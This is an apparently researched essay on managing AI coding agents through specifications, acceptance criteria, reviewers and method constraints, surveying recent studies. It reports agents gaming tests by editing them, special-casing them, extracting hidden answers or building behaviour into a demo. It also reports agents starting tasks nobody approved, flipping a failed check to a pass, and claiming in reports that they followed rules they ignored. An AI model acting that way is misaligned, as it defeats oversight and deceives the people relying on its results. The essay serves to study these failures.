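Their study combines 99 Reddit posts and comments, interviews with 21 practitioners (eight of whom had built such tools), and SpecMine, a corpus of 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories. Most of their findings about the files come from a sample of 266 popular, active repositories containing 36,890 files. OpenSpec produced 78% of the files in that sample.

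Most interviewees who had used these tools but had not built one read only parts of the specifications or had other agents review them. Those who read them in full typically worked in organisations where several colleagues reviewed specifications together. In the repositories, 98.3% of the files had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments attached to specifications. These figures show only that recorded human review is rare, since people may have read the files without commenting or discussed them elsewhere.

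Specifications are long partly because they contain more than criteria. Most of the toolmakers said they kept implementation details, such as the names of functions and libraries, in other files. But an estimated 77.6% of the specifications in the sample included such details, and in 58.2% these took up a section or more. Both estimates come from an AI model's judgments of 1,000 documents. Users said they added the details when a task was hard for the agent or depended on something it couldn't know, such as a company's internal systems. The added details give the person approving the file more pages to read between criteria.

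A specification that names functions and libraries may go out of date sooner, because developers often rename or replace them without changing what the software does. The intended behaviour can change too. Suppose a specification says that a session expires after 30 minutes, but the code allows 60. The agent may have made a mistake, or the team may have later decided on 60 and changed only the code. Agarwal and colleagues point out that an automatic check can find the disagreement but can't tell whether to correct the code or the specification.

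Interviewees and Reddit users complained about this decay, but the study doesn't measure it. In the sample, 81.5% of the files had only one recorded revision, but many of these record a single completed change and never need updating, so the lack of revisions doesn't necessarily mean they were neglected.

Planning also takes time and money. One team reported on Reddit that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) as prompting the agent directly, and took about twice as long. After months of this, the team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". Most interviewees found agents more reliable with specifications, but couldn't separate that effect from improvements in the models over the same period.

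The manager can save effort by reading the criteria closely and skimming the rest. Most interviewees who set or checked acceptance criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, didn't mention verification as a difficulty. This is only an association in a small group, but Agarwal and colleagues reasonably recommend that people write or approve the criteria even when agents produce everything else.

### Do agents write complete criteria?

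A file that looks complete can be too easy to approve. In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) studied 18 pairs of students who had one week to build and publish an application using coding agents. The assignment required a specification for each part of the application before any code for that part. Each specification had to include verifiable acceptance criteria and state what was out of scope.

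Of the 277 specifications the students delivered, 86% listed acceptance criteria, 3,102 in total, and 85% stated what was out of scope. These shares are high, but the students' grades depended on including both sections. The researchers' scripts only checked for the headings and counted the criteria, without assessing whether each criterion was testable or matched what the students wanted.

Agents committed 191 of the specifications (69%) to the project's history. Students declared three as handwritten, and the origin of the other 83 is undeclared.

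| | Committed by an agent (191) | Origin undeclared (83) |
|---|---|---|
| Has acceptance criteria | 91% | 73% |
| Median length | 677 words | 197 words |
| No commit implements it | 12% | 69% |

Two teams seem to account for the agents' apparent advantage over students in writing complete specifications. About 22 of the undeclared specifications have no criteria, and a rough count from the project-by-project figures suggests that about 19 of these come from the two teams. One team had filled 13 files with only a title and a promise to add details later. Without these teams, about 95% of the undeclared specifications have criteria, and the agents' advantage disappears.

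Students did not necessarily write the "undeclared" files either. One team's original history had 39 commits and no specifications. On the last day, a student asked the agent for specifications that would appear to date from the start of the project, and the team then replaced its history with one containing 22 commits that added them. Almost all of those specifications have acceptance criteria, but criteria written after the code can describe what the code already does, so meeting them proves very little.

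Some prompts gave the agent little guidance. Of the 27 prompts the researchers found that asked for a specification, the shortest was "you can write the spec". Earlier messages may have told the agent more, but it still had to decide much of the criteria's content. In the survey that followed, 11 of the 33 respondents (33%) agreed that the specification was truly theirs, and 16 (48%) agreed that it described the system they had wanted. The other 52% disagreed or were unsure that it described that system, even though the file had all the right headings.

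### A separate reviewer

If the manager has no time to read the file, she could have a second agent review it. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied a process like this, which they had designed for Claude Code. A main agent writes a record of the user's decision, then a specification, a plan and a task list, and the user must approve each document before the next stage. A read-only reviewing agent checks every document against a fixed list of defects. Other agents then carry out the tasks, and each has a list of the files it may change.

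Abdo and Brom analysed nine pieces of work from seven of their own projects, including software, books and the paper itself. Reviewers' reports survive for four projects. In 15 of 20 documents from these projects, including all four specifications, the first review found at least one defect serious enough to block the work. A subjective acceptance criterion was among the most common reasons, cited 11 times. Only five of 111 reports listed no defects, although the reviewer's instructions described that as the expected result most of the time. Abdo and Brom had no independent way to tell how many of the reviewer's findings were real or how many defects it missed.

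A reviewer like this would be good at catching "The list is tidy", but it would not object to "No customer's last purchase is more than five years old", which is specific and easy to test. It compares a specification with the decision record behind it, so it could notice a criterion that goes beyond what the user approved. But if the main agent has written its misreading into the decision record, the two documents will match, and the reviewer doesn't normally see the conversation that would reveal the mistake.

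In the sessions with surviving transcripts, Claude Opus 5 produced nearly all the responses of both the main agent and the reviewer, so the reviewer may well understand "tidy" the same way the main agent does. In 39 of the 81 recorded review requests, the main agent had added its own text, such as a claim that it had already fixed earlier defects.

Sometimes the reviewer objected correctly, but the main agent went ahead anyway. While revising a book, the agent asked whether to replace a chapter's original figures. An ambiguous reply told it to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this as permission and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewer reported that nobody had approved them. The agent edited the tasks and started them within two minutes without asking again. Abdo and Brom later had to order it to restore the figures.

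The main agent also checked for changes to files. After each group of tasks, it compared the project folder with an earlier inventory and was supposed to stop if it found a change that no task had declared. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped because of the check in only four. Many were harmless, and a program that synchronised files with cloud storage caused six of the 11. But in one case, the agent logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the original verdict survived.

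The audit had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the reviewer or the file checks helped. It does show that an approval rule is weak when the agent can decide what counts as approval. A human's sign-off can mean just as little. Abdo and Brom cite a study by Adam Manji of a financial technology start-up that had begun requiring approval from someone other than the code's author. Of the next 263 changes merged into the main version of its software, 71 had only approvals that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

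### Questions before the work starts

A reviewer works from what the first agent wrote down, but asking the manager what she means brings in new information. It also takes her less time than reading a long specification. For example, the agent could ask, "Should I remove customers who haven't bought anything for years?"

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) measured how much such questions help. Its 100 programming tasks come from real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000. A coding agent receives an incomplete request and can ask any number of questions of a simulated client, an AI model that knows the full requirements. The agent then writes the software without further help. A task counts as passed only if the software passes every acceptance test, and the agent never sees the tests.

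Two of the nine models also attempted the tasks without asking anything, and again with the full requirements from the start.

| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered 62% of the gap between an incomplete request and a full one for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. GPT-6 Astra had the best result after questions among all nine models, at 67%. Li and colleagues had also used this model to help create the tasks.

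Some of this gain has little to do with vague words. The tests work only if the program starts in a particular way and its output has a particular format, and the agents had instructions to ask about both. An agent that couldn't ask might have understood the client's purpose and still failed because its output was in the wrong format.

The simulated client was also unusually helpful. It had access to every requirement and was always available, and another AI model checked its replies before the agent saw them. A real manager may not decide what to do about the three brothers who share an email address until she sees their rows. In the original Upwork conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the recorded exchange. The rest came up later, when an agent that asks only at the start would already be working.

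Agents sometimes misunderstood the answers too. In a separate run after the conversation, each agent answered questions about what the client wanted. Depending on the model, agents gave wrong answers about 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. These answers helped predict whether the software would work. When an agent explained a requirement correctly, its software passed that requirement's tests 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 34% to 68% when the explanation was wrong.

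The manager can use this without a benchmark. Before the agent starts, she can ask, "What will happen to a customer who last bought something in 2019?" If the agent replies that the program will delete the customer, she will see the misreading. An agent left to ask its own questions may never raise the subject, because it doesn't know it has misunderstood.

### Checks at each step

All these remedies apply before the agent starts work. *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy that applies during the work. The system receives a task and a plan in ordinary language. Before the first step, an AI model derives a numbered list of constraints from the task, each stating one requirement. After a step, the system selects the relevant constraints. One call to the model assesses whether the result violates a constraint, and a second call turns that assessment into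 a verdict. If the result fails, the system repeats the step with an explanation of the error.

They tested it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 1,000 problems in which the system had to find a meeting time that suited everyone.

| Method | Answers that match the reference |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o following a plan by itself | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o without a plan | 58.3% |
| RunAgent without constraint checks | 75.4% |
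| RunAgent with constraint checks | 81.1% |

The constraint checks added 5.7 percentage points. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o came from the rest of the system, which carries out one step at a time and can write code for calculations. The exact gain from the checks is uncertain because some problems have several good answers. Srivastava and colleagues inspected the full system's mismatches by hand and found that 51 were correct, which raises its score to 86.2%. They don't report a similar inspection for the version without checks.

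A scheduling problem states who is free and when, so a model deriving constraints from it has little to misread. "Tidy the customer contact list" doesn't define "tidy", so the same model would have to decide what the word requires. If it decided wrongly, it could write a wrong constraint as easily as a wrong criterion, and it would then check every step against that constraint.

RunAgent does let a user add what Srivastava and colleagues call facts, which can settle what a word means, such as whether a "day" includes the night. The manager could add, "A customer who has bought nothing for five years is still a customer." But RunAgent uses facts only to check results, so the executor might still delete the lapsed customers on its first attempt. She should have it work on a copy. If a step keeps failing, RunAgent eventually lets the model complete it without further checks and moves on. For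 a list of customers, she would do better to have the system stop and ask her.

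## Does meeting the criteria show that the step was done as asked?

Even if the manager has corrected the criteria and the checker reports that the finished list meets all of them, she can't be sure it is the list she asked for. Unwanted work can meet the criteria, as when a list with every phone number blanked out met hers. Good work can also fail, since a list that correctly keeps a row for each of the three brothers doesn't meet the email criterion.

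The best recent evidence on both errors comes from software, where researchers can run hundreds of tests on an agent's work and then inspect the code.

### A perfect score without the library

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, gave AI coding agents a working on-screen table with selectable rows and sortable, resizable columns. The agents had to rebuild it in Angular, a different web framework. The task file specified a library of "standalone, reusable building blocks" that other programmers could use in their own applications, and ruled out "monolithic demos".

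The researchers had 222 automated tests that compared the new table's behaviour with the original's. A table has no behaviour to test until some application displays it, so the tests ran against a demo application, which was supposed to use the library. There were three conditions:

- The agents had no access to the tests.
- The agents could run the tests and see which ones failed, but couldn't read the test code. Their instructions called the tests "a development aid, not as the goal".
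- The agents could run the tests in the same way, but the instructions left out that warning and some other guidance.

Both agents were GitHub Copilot CLI, one running on Claude Opus 4.7 and the other on GPT-5.5. Each made three attempts per condition, for a total of 18 runs. Ma and colleagues then checked whether each library had working code for selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation, and whether the demo used that code.

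| Condition | Model | Tests passed in each run | Library parts unused or missing (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| No tests | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Tests without warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
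| Tests without warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents built real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. With the tests, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222, but in 7 of the 12 runs the agent wrote some of the behaviour directly into the demo. For 12 of the 20 library parts affected, the library had working code that the demo didn't use. For the other 8, it had no working code. One GPT-5.5 agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

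To confirm that the ignored code played no part in the score, Ma and colleagues disabled it and ran the tests again. A Claude run and a GPT-5.5 run with perfect scores had each passed all 29 resizing tests. With the library's resizing code disabled, the Claude run passed only 17, but the GPT-5.5 run still passed all 29 because its demo had a separate copy of that code. Disabling the other 11 ignored parts made no difference either. A programmer who installed one of these libraries would be relying on code that the tests had never run.

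Every run's task file included a request for a reusable library, but no test covered it. GPT-5.5 neglected the request in five of its six runs with tests. Claude neglected it in two of six, both of them runs without the warning. In the other GPT-5.5 run, the agent never ran the tests, finished in about nine minutes with its library intact, and scored 161. With six runs per model, the difference between five and two could easily be chance.

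The study covers one task and one agent product. Ma and colleagues argue that a well-controlled case is enough to show that this can happen, and they leave open how often it does. That is reasonable, although the runs without tests are an imperfect comparison. The researchers say the agents in those runs delivered no demo, so they had nowhere else to put the behaviour. One of their libraries also had no component for arrow-key navigation, which the audit didn't count against it. The researchers had to write the missing demos by hand, and correcting one lowered its score from 170 to 148, so the low scores are approximate.

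### Why the unmeasured part suffers

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) modeled this problem for human workers in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, a worker divides his effort between a task his employer can measure and one she can't. If she rewards the measured task, any time he spends on the other is time he could have spent earning the reward. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends less time encouraging curiosity.

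A simplified version with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. The assistant spends t₁ hours removing duplicates, which the manager can count, and t₂ hours correcting phone numbers, which she can't. He is content to work eight hours in total, and working more or less than that costs him (t₁ + t₂ − 8)²/2. If she pays a bonus b for each hour's worth of duplicates removed, he chooses his hours to maximise

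> b·t₁ − (t₁ + t₂ − 8)²/2

Without a bonus, he works eight hours and doesn't mind how he divides them, so if she asks for five hours on duplicates and three on phone numbers, he does that. With a bonus of 2, he works ten hours, because beyond that the extra pay isn't worth the effort to him. Moving an hour from phone numbers to duplicates earns him 2 and takes no extra effort, so he spends all ten on duplicates. Even with a bonus of 0.1, he would spend all his time on duplicates, though he would work only 8.1 hours.

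Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage with no bonus can be the best contract when the unmeasured task is essential. The simplified assistant is an extreme case, because he takes no pride in accurate phone numbers and nobody will complain to him about wrong ones.

The agents in Ma and colleagues' study earned no bonus, but their work shows a similar pattern. When Claude had the tests, it worked longer but did less of what they didn't measure. Its three runs without the tests took 17 to 27 minutes, and in each it wrote 10 or 11 files of its own tests and prepared the library for publication. Its six runs with the tests took 65 to 221 minutes, and it did neither in any of them.

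The cause may still be different. No run hit a time or token limit, so the agents did not have to choose between passing the tests and building the library. They may have treated "all tests pass" as "done". Developers often train models by rewarding them for passing automatic checks, which could encourage that habit, but Ma and colleagues regard this as an open question.

### When the tests contradict the request

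The 222 tests were correct but incomplete. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied what agents do when a test is wrong, by altering the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written description. In one task the correct count for a certain input is 2, but the altered test expects 3. That test makes both errors, since it rejects every correct program and accepts only programs that violate the description.

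The agents had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. GPT-5 nevertheless passed the altered tests in 76% of 349 repair tasks from real software projects. It passed 54% in a second version of these tasks, where the tests also contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of 103 self-contained programming problems with one altered value each.

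Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the answer needed to pass, or created a value that counted as equal to any text. The assistant who blanks out the brothers' email address to satisfy two conflicting criteria does something similar.

Those models date from 2025, but the problem has persisted. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counts as cheating any attempt to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

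| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting only the passes suggests that the model can handle more than six weeks of full-time work, whereas METR's usual method gives about a day and a half. METR considers none of the three figures robust. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

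In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. An answer copied this way may be correct even though the procedure was wrong.

### Would the person who asked accept the work?

An agent can pass the tests without cheating and still produce unacceptable work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects without seeing the tests. Each task had taken people 20 minutes to four hours. The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches (proposed changes to the code) by hand, and none was ready to use.

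Only four of the agent's 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated very roughly that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed. The original programmers had needed 1.3 hours on average to do a whole task, so the agent's work was useful but unfinished.

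In a larger follow-up in March 2026, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects judge 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the automated tests. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair problems that AI companies have widely used to compare coding models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch.

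The maintainers also judged 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had previously accepted, and this time they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% counted as 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches had only stylistic faults, but others broke different parts of the program or didn't solve the problem. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, so current models may do better. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human programmer normally would. METR therefore claims only that the test scores made the agents look more useful than they were, not that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

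### Criteria that reject good work

The same benchmark also fails correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the solution that the description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't requested.

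In one of the 49, the task was to make a program show information about data types in its diagrams. The tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original programmer happened to choose. An agent that solved the problem but used a different name would fail. In one of the 26, the description covered one fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 kept failing, and a faulty test is one reason a model might keep failing. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the share would be 16.4%. Even that would be a lot for a set in which three experts had screened every problem for these faults.

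METR's maintainers found far fewer wrongful rejections. They looked at 31 AI patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one problem. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI concentrated on the problems most likely to have bad tests, and even a bad test causes no wrongful rejection when the patch is wrong anyway. METR's sample is also too small to rule out a considerably higher rate.

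After the February audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and only those were reviewed further. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all 731), while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

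Some of these faults were tests so incomplete that unfinished work could pass. The engineers found such tests in 9.4% of the 731 tasks, and the agents found them in 4.1%. So a benchmark can reject good work and also accept bad work, and its overall score doesn't show how often each happens.

Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Some of these passes could be due to incomplete tests and others to copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

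OpenAI has a stake in these findings because the benchmarks rank its models. But the examples it published from SWE-bench Verified come from public code, so anyone can check them.

### Adding more criteria

If the tests don't cover something the manager wants, she can add a criterion for it. Ma and colleagues' audit shows that this was possible for the library. "The demo gets its sorting from the library" is a pass-or-fail condition that a program can check, and disabling the library's code is an even stricter check. But Ma and colleagues didn't give the agents this criterion, so their study doesn't show whether the agents would have built a good library or neglected something else.

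Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests that if the manager could also measure corrected phone numbers and paid the same bonus for them, the assistant would have no reason to prefer working on duplicates. But he would still neglect any task she didn't measure, such as checking the spelling of names. Some qualities are hard to measure at all. METR gives the example of documentation, whose quality is hard to test automatically.

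Each additional criterion also adds a chance of rejecting good work. If each of twenty criteria wrongly failed a good list 2% of the time, independently of the others, a good list would fail at least one of them 33% of the time.

Holmström and Milgrom's other remedy is to put less weight on the measured part, which is roughly what the warning in Ma and colleagues' instructions did. Agents neglected the library in two of six runs with the warning and five of six without it. But there were few runs, and the researchers changed other instructions at the same time.

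The executor also needs a way to dispute a criterion, just as it does with an exclusion. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a human. On the repair tasks with contradictory tests, this cut the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Stricter instructions also reduced cheating. On the self-contained problems, telling GPT-5 to stop if a test was flawed cut its rate to 1%, from 92% with loose instructions. On the repair tasks, stricter wording only cut it from 66% to 54%.

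### Hiding the criteria

Executors can't easily work toward tests they can't see. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. Letting the agents read but not edit the tests restored their performance on those tasks. It also stopped them from rewriting tests, though not from writing code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer.

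A hidden test covers no more than a visible one. METR hid the tests in its 2025 study, and all four patches that passed still needed work. Models can also find out about hidden tests. GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a hidden test set.

Hidden criteria can also be unfair to the executor. The tests that required the name `get_annotation` were hidden, so an agent could pass them only by guessing the name or remembering the original solution.

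The manager can avoid this by hiding the sample instead of the rule. She tells the assistant that every phone number must reach the customer, but not which fifty customers she will ring. He knows what he has to achieve, and he can be sure of passing only if he gets all the numbers right.

### Looking at the result

The best evidence for human review is METR's comparison, in which maintainers found faults in many patches that had passed the tests. But the maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches their projects had once accepted, which shows that a single reviewer's verdict is unreliable. They rated those patches about 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so many of the disagreements were probably over minor details. The manager can reduce such disagreements about the contact list by asking a reviewer to name the fault and say whether it makes the list unusable.

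The reviewer also has to examine the work itself, not just the executor's account of it. In one of Ma and colleagues' runs, the GPT-5.5 agent's closing message listed "selection/sort/sizing services" among what it had delivered. The library contained them, but the demo didn't use them. Someone who read the message and tried the demo would have noticed nothing wrong.

AI reviewers are cheaper but miss a lot of cheating. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read records of runs in which agents had cheated. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the self-contained problems but only 42% to 65% on the repair tasks. In one case, an agent was told to replace an outdated setting but wrote code that favoured it. The agent said this preserved compatibility with older versions, and the reviewer accepted the excuse.

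The manager can check a random sample instead of reading all ten thousand rows. If 5% of the rows contain a mistake that her criteria miss, a sample of fifty has a 92% chance of including at least one of those rows. If only 1% do, the chance falls to about 40%. She also has to recognise a mistake when she sees it. A blank phone number is obvious, but somebody would have to ring Ortiz's old number to find out that it's out of date.

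## Can the criteria also govern how the work is done?

The manager can't find out whether the assistant uploaded the list by sampling finished rows, however many she checks. Hospitals have a similar problem with sterile instruments. Staff can't test each instrument for microbes before a surgeon uses it, because testing means unwrapping it, and then it is no longer sterile.

Clause 8.5.1 of ISO 9001:2015, the international standard for quality management, requires an organisation to validate a production or service process when nobody can verify its output by later monitoring or measurement. The organisation must show that the process can achieve the planned results, and must repeat this validation periodically. For a steriliser, staff might run a cycle with packets of hardy spores and check that none survive. They then use the same temperature, pressure and time for every load, and the record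 of those readings is their evidence that the load is sterile.

The rule suggests that a plan step should constrain the method when the harm would not show in the end state. To test for this, the manager can imagine that something she fears has already happened and ask whether her checker would notice it in the finished list. A comparison with the saved copy would show that Ortiz's newer row was missing, so an acceptance criterion is enough to cover that loss. The comparison wouldn't show an upload or an unapproved merger, so those need a method constraint.

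*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from banking. A customer reports an error by phone, and two AI agents handle the same request in separate runs by filing the same dispute. The bank wants written confirmation, and a US rule called Regulation E requires it to tell the customer so and give the address to send it to. Only one agent passes this on. The bank's dispute records are identical, but a customer who isn't told may never send the letter.

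Validation suits a steriliser because the machine does the same thing each time, as does a script. If a script handles fifty varied rows correctly, the assistant can run it unchanged on the rest of the list. An AI agent that edits the rows itself may work differently on the next fifty, so a successful trial is weaker evidence that it will get the rest right. The manager can instead have the agent write a script, test it, and let only the script edit the real list.

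### Kinds of method constraint

Developers already put many such constraints in their requests to coding agents. *ANCHOR*, a benchmark that tests whether agents follow them, sorts constraints from real requests into ten categories. Some, such as code style, concern the result, while others concern the order of the work, the tools, the user's approval or the final report. A limit on effort, such as a maximum number of attempts, also constrains the method.

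| Kind | Example from the contact list | What the run record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Save a copy before deleting any row | The time of each action |
| Tools | Use no outside service | Every program the assistant ran and every connection from his computer |
| Approval | The manager approves each merger first | Her reply, its time and the merger it covers |
| Reporting | List every deleted row in the closing message | The message, and the edit history to compare it with |
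| Effort | Ask for help after three failed attempts | A count of the attempts |

Proving that something happened takes less evidence than proving that it didn't. One log entry is enough to prove that the assistant saved a copy, but proving that he used no outside service requires a complete log.

The executor's own report cannot replace the record, because an agent may write that it followed a rule when it did not. In ANCHOR, about a fifth of the AI judge's disagreements with a panel of five engineers concerned agents that had acknowledged a constraint in their final report without acting on it. The judge was more lenient than the engineers in these cases.

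Approvals need especially exact records, because permission for one action can look like permission for the next. In one project, Abdo and Brom approved deleting some temporary files that a cloud-storage program had left behind. The agent later deleted similar files in two rounds of work without asking. With only "deletion approved" in the log, a reader could not have told the approved deletion from the later ones.

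A constraint on method can also be as hard to check as "tidy" until somebody rewords it. Regulation E requires the bank to give the customer the information when she reports the error. CXBench instead checks whether the agent gave it before asking her to confirm the draft dispute. This is easier to check in a transcript, but it allows the agent to wait longer.

### How often do correct results hide broken procedures?

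In tests of customer service, they often do. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, used a benchmark called τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. It counts a run as successful mainly if the agent leaves the right records, such as a cancelled booking. Cao and colleagues then applied what they call Procedure-Aware Evaluation. An AI judge, GPT-5, read the company's policy, the expected solution and the whole transcript, and looked for six kinds of violation:

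- the agent did something the policy forbids;
- it misstated the policy to the customer;
- its account of its actions didn't match what it had done;
- it misreported data, such as a price;
- it ignored or misread what the customer wanted;
- it left a question unanswered.

The last column of the table is approximate because it comes from the rounded rates.

| Model | Service | Successful runs | Successful runs without a violation | Share of successes with a violation |
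|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The range of 27% to 78% includes more than forbidden methods, because only the first kind of violation is an action against policy. In the airline runs that the researchers examined by hand, such actions made up 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the model. Most of the rest were false or unsupported statements, which can also harm a customer and don't show up in the final records either.

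The researchers confirmed 89% of 150 randomly chosen findings by the judge, and 94% to 95% of its verdicts on 131 airline runs. These checks measure false alarms but not missed violations. That matters for the comparison between models because GPT-5, which came out best, judged its own runs as well as those of two competitors. All three models date from 2025 and the study from March 2026, so current models may do better.

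CXBench reports newer figures, from October 2026, for seven models that each attempted 120 tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. Of the 840 runs, 582 (69.3%) reached the right final records. But 466 of those (80.1%) broke at least one process requirement, so only 116 runs (13.8%) passed both checks.

A manager who chose a model by results alone could pick the wrong one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached the right result in 77.5% of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 64.2%, but GPT-5.4 passed both checks in 20.8% of tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 13.3%. With 120 tasks per model, the difference in passing both checks could be due to chance.

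Most of these findings depend on another AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fixed rules, such as a required order of events, caught 137 of the 466 violating runs, and the judge alone caught the other 329. An expert reviewed 120 runs by one model, and the published error rates imply that the judge wrongly passed ten of them and wrongly failed four. This suggests the judge may have been too lenient overall, but Yu and colleagues had used the same runs to refine it, so it could perform differently on others. They also caution that a violation in the benchmark doesn't establish that a company broke the law.

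An earlier result on an older model shows how much such rates depend on which rules count. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) used an AI tool called AgentPex to check customer-service runs. It flagged violations in 48 (83%) of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score. But 449 of the 723 violations it logged across all of that model's runs concerned a single rule, which forbade the agent to write to the customer and use a tool in the same message. Few customers would notice or care if an agent broke that rule. Another model, o4-mini, changed accounts without the required identity check in seven instances, and a count that treats both kinds of violation alike is a poor measure of harm.

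### Do agents follow method constraints?

In those tests, most of the rules came from an agent's standing instructions. ANCHOR's tasks are closer to plan steps because each has its own constraints. A developer might tell the agent to reproduce a fault before fixing it and to add a test before reporting the work complete.

The benchmark has 358 coding tasks from 23 software projects, with 2,836 single constraints, or about eight per task. Another 600 items check whether the agent met two constraints together, did one before the other, or respected the more important one when they conflicted. The researchers tested 19 configurations: nine models in each of two agent programs, OpenCode and Cline, and Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline only.

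Claude Opus 4.8 did best, meeting 70.1% of the individual constraints and completing 43.6% of the tasks. It met every checked item in 19.0% of the tasks, the highest share of any configuration. So it completed at least 24.6% of the tasks without meeting every checked item.

The drop from 70.1% to 19.0% is less alarming than it looks, because a long checklist automatically produces one. If an agent met each of ten items 69% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all ten about 2% of the time. The all-item score is also stricter than the instructions, because a task fails even when two constraints conflict and the agent correctly sacrifices the less important one.

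The differences between kinds of constraint are more useful. These are averages over 14 configurations, for seven of the ten categories:

| Kind of constraint | Share met |
|---|---|
| Reporting | 41.0% |
| Workflow, including order and approval | 50.1% |
| Use of tools | 55.7% |
| Testing | 56.6% |
| Scope of the changes | 66.6% |
| Security | 68.7% |
| Dependencies and build | 72.4% |

An agent can satisfy many of the constraints near the bottom by leaving something alone, such as the list of outside libraries, but to meet an ordering constraint it has to remember the rule at the right moment. Agents satisfied only 46.7% of the items that required one thing before another, compared with 58.1% of those that required both in any order. The true figure for ordering may be lower, because the AI judge sometimes accepted the right actions in the wrong sequence. The constraints that agents follow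 least are mostly ones that a plan writer can't check by looking at the end state.

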